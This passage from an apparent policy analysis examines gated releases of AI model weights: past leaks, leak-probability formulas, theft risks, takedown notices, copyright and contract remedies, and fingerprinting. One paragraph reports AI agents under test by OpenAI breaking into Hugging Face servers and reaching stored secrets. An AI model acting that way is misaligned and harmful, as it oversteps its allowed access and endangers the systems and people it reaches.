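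One employee could leak the model without the customer's approval. A contract can make a customer liable for what its staff do, but it does not stop someone with access from copying a 49 GB file. The number of customers is also a poor guide to how many people could reach the weights. In a similar case, about 40 companies had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought this probably meant thousands of people (Fortune, 2026). Mistral has not said how many people at its customers could open the files.

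Mistral's customers, a smaller group than LLaMA's recipients, may have kept their copies private for longer. LLaMA leaked within a week of its release. Mistral's customers could have had their model for up to four months before the leak, but Mistral has not said when it delivered the weights, so the interval could have been much shorter.

The miqu leak shows that model weights shared with a small group of commercial partners can leak without any hacking, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Journalists covered this arrangement because of the leak, and they have nothing to report when a customer keeps its copy safe. Mistral may also have been less careful than another developer would be. Mensch said that the company had distributed the model "quite openly", and both Mistral and its customers may have seen little need to guard an old model. Stricter limits on which employees could copy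 the weights might have prevented this leak.

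## Estimating the chance that a gated release leaks

LLaMA and miqu are famous because they leaked. Estimating how likely the next gated release is to leak also requires a count of the releases that stayed private, and there appears to be no public register of those. The known cases are few and mostly poorly documented, but they give a rough sense of what raises the risk. A simple formula shows how quickly a small risk per holder adds up.

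### Releases with and without a known leak

OpenAI ran an early partner-only arrangement in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news or abusive posts, so it published smaller versions first and held back the largest for nine months. Meanwhile, it worked with four partners: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute. OpenAI gave each partner the model itself, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). At most four outside organisations therefore had the weights.

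The partners signed an agreement to use the model only for approved internal research, not to pass it to anyone else, and to report to OpenAI every four weeks. Their liability was unlimited. Solaiman and colleagues mention no leak. OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, so the partners had to keep it private for nine months at most.

Restricting access to a model's weights does not prevent others from training a comparable model. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently built close replications of GPT-2 without leaked weights. The Munich student, Connor Leahy, had planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Brown group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

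Meta's OPT-175B, a language model from 2022, had far more holders. In late July, Meta (2022) reported that more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had requested access since May and that it had approved 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories. It favoured applicants with earlier publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan. Staff checked each form by hand before sending a download link. Meta mentioned no leak in that update, which covers less than three months. The company later said it had shared LLaMA in the same way, and LLaMA's weights leaked within a week the following spring.

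Stable Diffusion leaked after its release to researchers but before its public release. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Stability AI offered the weights to approved researchers through Hugging Face and promised a public release soon. It also had more than 10,000 beta testers making 1.7 million images a day, but they were probably using a hosted version, so they do not count as holders of the weights. Solaiman puts the leak 12 days after hosted access began. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, which relies on a single news report, dates the incident to 17 August 2022 and adds that 4chan users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the model. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, dates the public release to 22 August. If the database's date is right, the leak came about five days before the public release.

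Stability AI gated another image model, SDXL 0.9, in the summer of 2023 while it prepared version 1.0. Hobbyists were soon sharing copies they described as leaked. It is unclear how many researchers the company had approved or which of them, if any, leaked the weights.

In July 2024, the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B appeared on 4chan a day before Meta published them. The GenAI360 newsletter issue *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* put the files at almost 820 GB, about the size of 405 billion weights at two bytes each, and traced them to a Hugging Face repository. It described the leak as accidental but put that word in quotation marks. Someone may have leaked the files deliberately, or Meta or a partner may have exposed them by accident while preparing the launch.

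A year later OpenAI had a smaller mishap with gpt-oss, a pair of models it published on 5 August 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). Just before the launch, people found repositories with the models' names on accounts that included OpenAI staff. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* describes screenshots of these repositories, since deleted, and a leaked configuration file. OpenAI later joked about the leak in *Introducing gpt-oss*, where a sample prompt asks the model to work out its own design from the leaked details. A configuration file describes how a model is built but contains no weights, so on this evidence gpt-oss does not count as a weight leak.

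AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, is the hardest case to classify. Google DeepMind opened its weights to approved scientists in November 2024. The weights are only for non-commercial organisations, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Google DeepMind decides on each request at its sole discretion, aims to answer within two or three business days, and forbids anyone to use weights that did not come directly from Google. Yet LocalFold, a project that runs such models in a web browser, offers the public a compressed 265 MB folder labelled as AlphaFold 3. It is unclear from the label whether the folder comes from Google's gated weights, and if it does, Google may have agreed to it.

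| Release | Who had the weights | Size, or what it runs on | Known leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | At most four partner institutions | About 3 GB at two bytes per weight | None mentioned in OpenAI's report |
| OPT-175B, 2022 | 668 approved entities by July | About 350 GB at two bytes per weight | None mentioned in Meta's July 2022 update |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Approved researchers, number unclear | A consumer graphics card | Yes, 12 days after hosted access began |
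| LLaMA, 2023 | Up to about 4,000 approved researchers | 235 GB for all four sizes | Yes, within about a week |
| SDXL 0.9, 2023 | Approved researchers, number unclear | A consumer graphics card | Yes, according to hobbyists |
| miqu, 2023–24 | A few customers of Mistral | 49 GB for the largest leaked file | Yes, within about four months |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Unclear | Almost 820 GB | Yes, a day before public release |
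| AlphaFold 3, from 2024 | Approved non-commercial users, number unclear | – | Unclear |

### Why the table does not give a leak rate

Five of these eight releases leaked, or 63 percent, but this figure overstates the leak rate because releases that stay private rarely make the news. The number of such releases is unknown. If the five leaks came from 500 releases, for example, they would suggest that gated weights usually stay private.

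Unnoticed copying, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. All the leaks in the table became known because somebody posted the weights publicly. A researcher who sends the files to a friend at another laboratory, or an employee who takes a copy to a new job, leaves no such trace, and a spy would take care to avoid leaving one. Even a public leak can go unconfirmed at first, as miqu's did for about three days. For GPT-2 and OPT-175B, we can say only that the developers' accounts mention no leak.

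Stable Diffusion, SDXL and Llama 3.1 405B were all due to become public within days or weeks when they leaked. A holder who knows a model will soon be public may think that posting it early does no harm, and the developer has less reason to guard it closely. The LLaMA and miqu leaks are more relevant to someone who plans to keep a model gated for years, but they are only two cases, and there is not even a rough count of comparable releases.

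### What seems to raise the risk

Demand may affect the chance of a leak more than any other factor. Meta received more than 100,000 requests for LLaMA, about 25 for every researcher it approved, and 4,500 for OPT-175B, about seven for every entity it approved. The LLaMA figures may include people who applied after the leak made the model famous. When many people want a model and cannot get it, those who have it can expect gratitude for sharing it, and others have a reason to ask or pay for a copy.

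Good alternatives reduce demand for gated weights. A scientist whom Google turns down for AlphaFold 3 can use much the same software to run one of the seven published models of the same type in *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package*, a collection on Hugging Face. GPT-2's partners may have found it easier to prevent a leak because anyone who badly wanted such a model could soon download the Brown group's version.

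Demand also depends on how easy a model is to run. OPT-175B needed several data-centre chips, so few hobbyists had any use for it. Stable Diffusion ran on a consumer graphics card with less than 10 GB of memory, and Willison had the second-smallest LLaMA model working on a laptop soon after the leak, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA*. But heavy hardware requirements offer limited protection, since Llama 3.1 405B leaked even though hardly anyone could run it at home.

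File size offers even less protection against leaks. Llama 3.1 405B is 820 GB, which takes under two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A transfer that large might set off an alarm on a well-monitored company network, but the size is unlikely to stop a researcher whose job involves downloading large files.

The evidence on vetting is mixed. Meta checked OPT applicants by hand. It said it used the same approach for LLaMA, but the larger number of LLaMA approvals suggests that it checked those applicants less closely. Mistral chose its customers itself and still had a leak. Checking an applicant's publications and email address can keep out people who lie about who they are, but it does little to predict what a genuine researcher will later do with the file.

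The number of holders is the only factor that a developer fully controls when it starts granting access, and its effect on the chance of a leak is the easiest to calculate.

### From one holder to many

Suppose that each of n holders has the same probability p of leaking the weights, and that what one holder does has no bearing on the others. A single holder keeps the weights private with probability 1 − p. All n of them do so with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

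P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

One leaked copy is enough to supply everyone else. No one appears to have measured p for people who hold model weights, so the table uses three assumed values. The columns for 4, 668 and 4,000 holders correspond to the GPT-2 partnerships, OPT-175B and the upper estimate for LLaMA.

| Chance that any one holder leaks | 4 holders | 100 holders | 668 holders | 4,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
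| 0.01 percent | 0.04 percent | 1 percent | 6 percent | 33 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.4 percent | 10 percent | 49 percent | 98 percent |
| 1 percent | 4 percent | 63 percent | 99.9 percent | Almost certain |

If each holder has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the weights, a release to 668 holders would still leak about half the time. While the total risk is small, it is close to the number of holders times the chance that each one leaks, so going from four holders to forty makes a leak almost ten times as likely. Halving the number of holders helps as much as halving each holder's chance of leaking, and it is usually easier.

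The known cases leave a wide range for p, so any single precise figure is a guess. If none of OPT's 668 holders had leaked the model by July 2022, p for that period was probably below 0.45 percent, because at any higher value the chance of no leak would have been under 5 percent. LLaMA did leak, and for a leak among its 4,000 holders to have had at least a 5 percent chance, p must have been above roughly 0.0013 percent. The upper limit is about 350 times the lower one. For a planned release to forty holders, these limits put the chance of a leak anywhere between 0.05 percent and 16 percent, and even this range assumes that the new holders resemble the old ones and that nobody secretly copied OPT.

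### Staff, time and shared causes

The formula works only if n counts the people or organisations that p describes. If each of four partners lets 25 employees open the weights, and each employee has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking them, there are 100 possible leakers. The risk of a leak is then nearly 10 percent, whereas setting n to four would give 0.4 percent. A developer can count organisations instead of employees and keep n at four, but must then use a much higher p.

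Google's terms for AlphaFold 3 make this count easier. Every user at the University of Hong Kong has to request and download a personal copy, according to *AlphaFold 3*, the university's guidance page for researchers. Google therefore has a list of people rather than universities. It provides the weights for AlphaGenome, a newer model that interprets DNA sequences, to organisations, according to its *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*. A list of organisations is shorter, but each entry may represent many people.

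Time matters as well, since a holder who behaves well in the first month can still leak the weights in the twentieth. If p is the chance of a leak per month and the holders keep the weights for t months, the formula becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If four holders each have a 0.1 percent risk of leaking the model each month, the chance of a leak over two years is about 9 percent. If each holder has 25 employees with access and the same monthly risk applies to every employee, the chance rises to 91 percent. The second estimate is pessimistic, because it implies that more than 1 percent of these employees would leak the model every year. Both estimates also assume that the monthly risk stays constant. Interest in a model usually fades as better ones appear, which makes a late leak less likely, but staff turnover and forgotten backup copies make one more likely.

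Holders are not really independent, and treating them as if they were can overstate the chance of a leak. Suppose 668 holders each have an average 0.1 percent chance of leaking a model. If they were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 49 percent. But suppose the risk depends on public demand for the model. Nine times out of ten, demand is low and each holder has a 0.01 percent chance of leaking it. One time in ten, demand is high and the chance is 0.91 percent. The average is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of at least one leak falls to about 16 percent because the risk is concentrated in the few releases with high demand.

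The lower figure should not reassure a developer much, because a leak is almost certain if its model becomes a sensation. The developer will often know in advance whether that will happen, since a model capable enough to be worth gating tends to be one that many people want.

Holders can also influence one another in ways that make a leak more likely. One may pass the file to a colleague, which raises n by adding a holder whom the developer never approved. Others may hear rumours that a leak is coming and decide that their own discretion no longer matters, which raises p.

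### Holders who mean well

The leaks counted in p could come from malice or carelessness, but people who leak weights may also believe they are doing good, as the "over-enthusiastic" employee behind miqu perhaps did. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why a group of well-meaning people is still likely to contain someone who acts when nobody should.

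In their model, each of N people can take some action alone, and each wants to take it only if it would benefit everyone. Nobody knows the action's true value, V, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each person forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and unbiased, so the group's average estimate is close to V. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, because if it is above zero, the person who made it will act and the others cannot undo the action.

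Applied to a gated release, the action is publishing the weights and the people are the holders. Suppose that publication really is a bad idea, and that the harm is twice the typical size of a judge's error (two standard deviations, in statistical terms). If errors follow the normal bell curve, one judge has a 2.3 percent chance of mistakenly favouring publication. The chance that at least one judge does so is:

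- with 5 judges, 1 − 0.977^5, or about 11 percent;
- with 100 judges, 1 − 0.977^100, or about 90 percent.

With more judges, the most optimistic one tends to be further from the truth, even if each judge is as careful as before. The highest estimate of the value of publishing is on average about 1.2 standard deviations too high among five judges and about 2.5 among a hundred. When the harm is only one standard deviation, four judges are enough to make publication about as likely as not. A leak risk of 0.1 percent per holder corresponds to a harm of about 3.1 standard deviations, so using that figure assumes that nearly everyone can see that publishing would be wrong.

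Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse problem, in which a project succeeds only if everybody takes part and any one person can spoil it. Keeping a model gated is such a project, since every holder must cooperate on every day of the release. One of their historical examples shows that outsiders who never agreed to keep a secret can also work it out. In the late 1970s, four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at a magazine, *The Progressive*, then pieced the mechanism together and published it. The students who replicated GPT-2 likewise had no obligation to the people keeping the secret. Leahy and the Brown group also disagreed about publishing, as the theory predicts, and those who favoured it prevailed.

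Taken literally, the model predicts far more leaks than there seem to be. If all 668 OPT holders had weighed up publication, with a harm of two standard deviations, a leak would have been practically certain. Most holders probably never consider publishing, because they have signed a licence, have work to do, and would risk their careers by breaking their promise. Bostrom and colleagues recommend similar behaviour, suggesting that people in this position defer to existing laws and customs. The holders who do weigh up publication are then a much smaller group, mainly people who feel strongly about openness or do not expect to be caught.

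Another reply is that sensible people can correct for the problem. Someone about to act alone can ask why nobody else has done so, and treat the others' restraint as evidence against acting. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that nobody should act unless their estimate of the action's value is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero when two people could act, or one standard deviation when four could. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse is not a flaw that affects every group, since people who allow for their own fallibility are less prone to it. That is true, but a holder can make the correction only by knowing roughly how many others there are, and developers seldom tell them. Nearly every holder also has to make it, because the person who doesn't is the one likely to leak.

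*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay posted online, questions whether acting alone is usually harmful. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their advice. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with access would probably have voted against it. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. The dispute matters for whether a leaker deserves blame, but it does not help a developer that wants to keep its weights restricted, because if publishing would do good, more holders will favour it and a leak becomes more likely.

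### Early warnings and the value of delay

Developers could have foreseen much of this before LLaMA. In February 2023, Solaiman warned about gated downloads and about approved users sharing their screens or passwords. That March, Bloomberg, the financial data company, decided not to release the weights of a language model it had trained partly on its own archive. It reasoned that even selective access for researchers could not guarantee against a leak. Bloomberg also worried that people can extract parts of the training data from a model's weights, so a leak could have exposed data that the company sells.

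Even so, Solaiman counted an unreliable gate as a barrier, and a barrier can delay a leak. The length of the delay depends on the number of holders. If each of n holders has a constant monthly risk p of leaking, the average wait for the first leak is 1 ÷ (n × p) months. At a risk of 0.1 percent a month, the average wait is about 21 years for four holders, six weeks for 668 and eight days for 4,000. The last figure is close to the time LLaMA took to leak, but one leak and an uncertain count of holders cannot confirm the assumed risk.

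A delay is useful only if it lasts long enough for its purpose. Solaiman writes that substantial research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Stable Diffusion's 12-day delay was too short for that. OpenAI's nine-month delay with GPT-2 gave its partners time to study how well people could recognise the model's writing and how extremists might use it. By the same calculation, if each holder has a monthly leak risk of 0.1 percent, the chance of lasting nine months without a leak is 96 percent with four holders and 0.2 percent with 668.

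### Theft from the developer

A model can also escape without any help from approved holders, because thieves can take the weights from the developer. This risk exists even when the developer shares them with nobody. If q is the chance of such a theft and it is independent of what the holders do, the total risk becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − q) × (1 − p)^n

Suppose that the developer's own chance of a leak, q, is 1 percent and each holder's, p, is 0.1 percent. With four holders, the total chance is 1.4 percent, most of it from the developer. With 668 holders, it is 49 percent, nearly all of it from the holders. Sharing with a few careful partners therefore adds little to the risk if the developer's security is weak, but a developer with excellent security may lose most of that protection by doing the same.

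The value of q is as uncertain as that of p. The lack of publicly confirmed thefts up to the end of 2025 is only weak evidence that theft is rare, since a competent thief would be unlikely to reveal one. In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, published an influential study of how attackers might steal weights, and found that developers would struggle to avoid significant gaps in their security. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company, the study identified 38 distinct methods of attack and defined five levels of security. Level 1 keeps out amateurs, level 3 should withstand organised criminals and disloyal insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that is a powerful state's main target.

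No laboratory publishes its level. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, and that a few were perhaps starting on level 4. This is one person's impression and may be out of date. If it is roughly right, a determined state could probably steal a leading model even if its developer had not shared it.

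In later RAND work, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the five levels from weights to the know-how behind them. They expect levels 4 and 5 for know-how to require isolated and shielded facilities, government-style vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel, some of it possibly with a government's help, which suggests why the top levels are so hard to reach. They consider weights easier to protect because a company can keep them in one place, on secured servers. A gated release gives up this advantage. Once a developer at level 3 sends its weights to a university department at level 1, a thief can attack the department instead, so p has to cover theft from each holder as well as deliberate leaks.

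Gated weights can also be stolen from the website that distributes them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which had hosted Stable Diffusion's weights for approved researchers. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also entered OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, a term that usually means passwords and access keys. Such access can expose gated weights, whether or not the agents took any. Theft estimates based on the years before AI systems could mount such attacks are probably too low.

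## Testing whether leaked weights can be recovered or suppressed

After a model's weights leak, the developer can ask websites to remove them, take legal action against people who have them, or try to identify the leaker. The best-documented attempt is the takedown notice that Meta sent to GitHub over LLaMA in March 2023. A takedown notice is usually the fastest remedy because it does not have to go through a court.

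### Meta's notice to GitHub

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998, a website can avoid liability for what its users post if it promptly removes material when a copyright owner complains. The owner does not have to prove its case first, so large sites tend to remove the material and leave the owner and the user to settle the dispute.

On 20 March 2023, a contractor called OpSec Online sent GitHub the *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) on Meta's behalf. The contractor claimed exclusive rights in LLaMA for Meta and listed only the address of Presser's download project, llama-dl. It also said that it had reviewed a representative number of the project's forks (copies made by other GitHub users) and believed that all or most of them infringed in the same way. GitHub logged the notice the next day. Because the project and its forks made up a network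 of more than 100 repositories, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network, which had 403.

The GitHub takedown was quick and far-reaching, but it did not remove any weights. The repositories held a script that downloaded the weights from Cloudflare, where Presser had stored them and where GitHub had no control. It is unclear whether Meta also complained to Cloudflare. Anyone who had saved the script could keep using it as long as Cloudflare kept the files, and a copy of shawwn's repository also exists on a server outside GitHub.

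The torrent did not depend on either company. Presser, writing as shawwn, had told readers weeks earlier that it "isn't going anywhere". A newcomer who could no longer find his script had to install a torrent program, and downloading all four models took about six hours instead of 98 minutes.

Meta also sent the notice late, 17 days after the date most American news outlets gave for the leak. By 5 March, one user had reported running the largest LLaMA model on a single rented chip for $1.50 an hour. An earlier notice would have kept some people from finding the script, but it would not have affected people like this user, who already had the weights.

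### The counter-notice

A user who thinks a takedown is wrong can send a counter-notice. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the company then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner has started legal action.

Presser sent a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not cover the material. A draft dated 31 March makes four arguments:

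- LLaMA learned from publicly available data, most of it in the public domain.
- Models learn facts and ideas, which nobody can own.
- The information in the weights cannot be separated from the way the weights express it. Under what lawyers call the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect an expression when there is practically no other way to express the same idea.
- Weights are the functional product of mathematical procedures, not creative expression.

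The draft comes after an instruction to write it, like one someone would give a chatbot, and leaves the sender's name and address blank. The version Presser sent may have been different.

The first argument is weak. Material that anyone can read online is often still copyrighted, and the legal status of the training data does not determine who owns the model. The fourth argument is much stronger, and legal scholars have since made similar arguments in more detail.

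GitHub restored the content, and Meta appeared to take no further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider report. If Presser sent his counter-notice on 31 March, the project would have been back by about 14 April under GitHub's rules, roughly three and a half weeks after the takedown. It is unclear whether GitHub also restored the 402 other repositories.

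Most leakers would find it harder than Presser did to send a counter-notice, because the sender must give a name and address and accept the authority of a US court. Presser was already known as the owner of llama-dl, but "llamanon" would have had to give up anonymity. A takedown may therefore last longer against an anonymous uploader, although that person can upload the files somewhere else.

LLaMA remained easy to find. By 22 April 2023, *LLaMA model* (2023), a guide for users of a popular program for running language models, linked to a torrent. By 17 July, the day before Meta published Llama 2, the guide recommended direct downloads of all four sizes from Hugging Face. In 2026, Hugging Face still listed a quantized version of the largest model, TheBloke's *LLaMA-65B-GGUF*, with up-to-date instructions for running it. Meta had little reason to keep trying to remove LLaMA once it had published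 a better model, so this does not show that a determined company would have failed to clear the main platforms.

### Does copyright protect weights?

Takedown notices depend on copyright. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns owners that facts, including data, are generally not copyrightable, and neither are web addresses. A file of weights consists of numbers, and llama-dl was useful mainly because it gave a computer their location online.

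*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) concludes that US copyright probably does not protect weights in most cases. One reason is that the US Copyright Office requires a human author with creative control over the work. A developer chooses the training data and the method, but an algorithm sets each weight. The Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to someone instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits training at least as well.

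The other reason is that weights are functional. US copyright does not cover systems or methods of operation, however valuable they are. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, traces this rule to an 1879 case about a book on bookkeeping. The Supreme Court held that copyright covered the book's description of the bookkeeping system but did not stop other people from using the system. McCabe argues that weights are also unprotected because they make a model work and nobody can read them as expression.

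Meta could have replied that US copyright law already protects files that people cannot read. Copying a program's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, infringes copyright, and people who download leaked weights also copy the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is translated from source code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights. They also consider the argument that weights are a protected compilation of the training data, but think it would be hard to win.

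These are scholars' predictions, and there appears to be no US judgment on the question. European law gives the makers of some databases a separate right, and Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* discusses whether weights could qualify for it.

On 31 March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, under China's law against unfair competition, but not under its copyright law, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). Douyin had accused the company behind a rival app, B612, of using its model for turning photographs into comic-style pictures. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) describes the ruling as the first in China to treat a model's structure and parameters as protected competitive interests. The ruling could help a developer whose leaked model turns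 up in a competitor's product, but it would help much less against a hobbyist or a criminal who runs the model in private.

### Meta's two positions on copyright

While Meta was asserting rights in LLaMA, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other writers were preparing to sue Meta for training the model on their books. In the suit, they also argued that LLaMA was a derivative work, meaning an adaptation of those books. Meta asked the court to dismiss that claim, according to Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta*.

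In June 2025, Meta won on the main claim about training. Barry Sookman's *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (2025) reports that the judge found Meta's use of thirteen authors' books highly transformative. Such a use can count as fair use, which US law allows without the owner's permission. McCabe adds that the authors had not produced evidence of harm to the market for their books.

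In a lawsuit over leaked weights, Meta would have to argue that the weights are creative expression but contain none of the authors' expression. These positions are not strictly contradictory, because a company could own a new work that is not an adaptation of the material used to train it. But the lawsuit could lead to close study of what the weights contain.

Henderson and Lemley describe a similar problem with terms of use. AI companies have collected training data from websites whose terms may forbid it, so they could strengthen the case against themselves by asking judges to enforce their own terms strictly. Henderson and Lemley found that some developers had suspended accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its model terms. Meta has not explained why it did not sue Presser, and bad publicity may have mattered as much as legal risk.

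### Trade secrets and other legal claims

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Baake (2026) notes in *Protecting AI As a Trade Secret Can Create a ‘Goldilocks’ Problem* that courts increasingly have to decide whether AI models qualify. A developer that shares weights with four partners under a confidentiality agreement can reasonably claim that they are still secret, but that claim is harder to make after sharing them with thousands of applicants.

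A leak also weakens the claim itself, because it is difficult to call the weights a secret when anyone can download them. The developer can still sue the leaker for the damage, and perhaps a company that knowingly used stolen weights. The law is most useful in the short time between the first unauthorised copy and public release, when a court order might still reach everyone involved, but for LLaMA that time may have been only minutes.

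The table compares the main legal claims. The points about hacking and digital locks draw on Henderson and Lemley's analysis of US law.

| Claim | Whom it could reach | Main obstacle after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Anyone who copies the weights | Weights may not be copyrightable |
| Trade secrets | The leaker, and others who knew the source | The weights may no longer be secret |
| Contract | The holder who signed | Strangers never agreed to it |
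| Unfair competition, as in the Chinese case | A business that uses the model to compete | Private users are hard to find and may not be competitors |
| US law against hacking | Someone who breaks into a computer to take the weights | An approved holder had permission to open the file |
| US ban on bypassing digital locks | Someone who defeats a lock on a copyrighted work | It applies only if copyright protects the weights |

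Developers also have trouble filling the gaps with general state-law claims, such as unjust enrichment. Federal copyright law overrides many state claims about copying, and can do so even when it does not protect the work itself. A developer whose weights fall outside copyright can therefore lose its state-law claim as well.

### What a contract can do

The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls contract drafting the last real line of defence for weights. OpenAI's 2019 agreement with its GPT-2 partners, described earlier, shows how strict such a contract can be.

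The agreement's limit on use makes it easier to show that a partner broke the terms, and unlimited liability gives a university a strong reason to control who can open the file. Reports every four weeks can reveal careless handling, but they come too late to stop a leak as fast as LLaMA's.

Contracts can also require deletion. According to ConductAtlas, the Llama 3 licence lets Meta terminate the agreement for any breach, and the user must then immediately delete the model and everything derived from it. A company that has built a product on Llama has a lot to lose by refusing, but Meta would still have to discover the breach and trust the company's word that it had deleted every copy.

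A contract doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. As Henderson and Lemley put it, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." Suppose a developer gives weights to a university, a researcher there posts them online, and a person in another country downloads them. The developer can sue the university for breaking its promise, and a court can order the university to pay damages and delete its copy. But the developer can't sue the person abroad for breach of contract, because that person made no promise.

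This is why the copyright question matters so much to a developer whose weights have leaked. If copyright protected the weights, the developer would have a claim against everyone who copied them, including people it had never dealt with. Without copyright, it has to rely mainly on a claim against the person who broke the contract, who may have little money. Henderson and Lemley also point out that researchers regularly repost models under different licences, even when they should not, so someone who downloads a reposted copy may never see the original terms.

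Courts sometimes enforce conditions that bind each new owner of a product. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would help AI companies, because the companies probably have no property right to which the conditions could attach.

### Tracing the leaker with fingerprints

A contract is of little use if the developer cannot tell which recipient broke it. LLaMA's leaker mistakenly left a personal download link in the torrent. A developer can trace leaks more reliably by hiding a different identifying pattern in each recipient's copy of the weights. This kind of watermark is called a fingerprint.

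A developer can train each copy of a model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. The developer can then send that prompt to a suspicious online service to test for a leaked copy without seeing the service's files. But further training can weaken this behavior, and a service that discovers the prompt can block it.

The developer can also hide the fingerprint in the weights themselves. Suppose it picks 10,000 weights and raises or lowers each one by 0.0001, using a different random pattern for each recipient. These changes are small enough to have little effect on the model's behaviour. When a copy leaks, the developer compares it with the original and looks for the recipient whose pattern matches the differences.

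The fingerprint can survive quantization, even though rounding removes most of the changes. In the earlier example from the miqu leak, the stored values were 0.0025 apart. A change of 0.0001 is one twenty-fifth of that gap, so about 400 of the 10,000 weights round to a value one step higher or lower than they would have without the fingerprint. All 400 moved in the direction of the leaker's pattern, while an innocent recipient's pattern would match about 200 of them, give or take 20.

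Fine-tuning makes the comparison noisier. Suppose it changes a typical weight by 0.001, ten times the size of the fingerprint, and that these changes have nothing to do with the pattern. They mostly cancel out when the developer averages over many weights:

0.001 ÷ √10,000 = 0.00001

The remaining noise is a tenth the size of the fingerprint, so the fingerprint still stands out. Using more weights would make it clearer. These figures are illustrative, and a developer would have to test its scheme on its own model, since heavy retraining could change the weights much more. A new model trained on the leaked model's answers would not carry this kind of fingerprint.

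Recipients who cooperate can damage a fingerprint more than one acting alone. If two recipients compare their copies, they will find that about half of the 10,000 chosen weights differ, and they can scramble those. The other half are the same in both copies, so comparing doesn't reveal them, and they still identify the pair. With five recipients, only about one-sixteenth of the chosen weights, or 625, are the same in every copy.

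A developer with many recipients also needs a test that rarely produces false matches. If each innocent recipient's copy has a 0.1 percent chance of matching by accident, a search through 4,000 recipients would wrongly implicate about four. Even a certain match would not prove who leaked the copy, just as the download link in LLaMA's torrent did not.

Fingerprints work mainly by deterring leaks. If knowing about them halved each holder's chance of leaking, from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, the chance of at least one leak among 668 holders would fall from 49 to 28 percent. That is a substantial benefit for a small change to the file, but it comes entirely before a leak. Unlike a lock built into hardware or the weights, a fingerprint does not stop a leaked copy from running, and people ran Mistral's model despite its watermark.

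### When a model is withdrawn

Platforms can also withdraw models that were never secret. In June 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan, an open model he had fine-tuned on millions of posts from a 4chan board known for hateful and extremist content. He had also let it post on the board without telling users it was a machine. After an outcry, Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled it.

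Hugging Face ended downloads of Kilcher's model from its site within days of the release, but Kilcher had published the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people redistribute what they download. A developer that publishes weights on such terms and then changes its mind cannot claim that people broke an agreement by sharing them.

Meta sent another legal notice in 2026, this time over altered versions of Llama models it had released to the public. A representative of Meta contacted the Heretic Free Software Project, which distributed the altered models. The project removed all its Llama derivatives from the repositories it controlled, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, which summarises a Reddit post. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* reports instead that the project had not yet said whether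 it would comply, possibly because the article describes an earlier stage. Neither page quotes the notice, and Meta's legal claims are not public.

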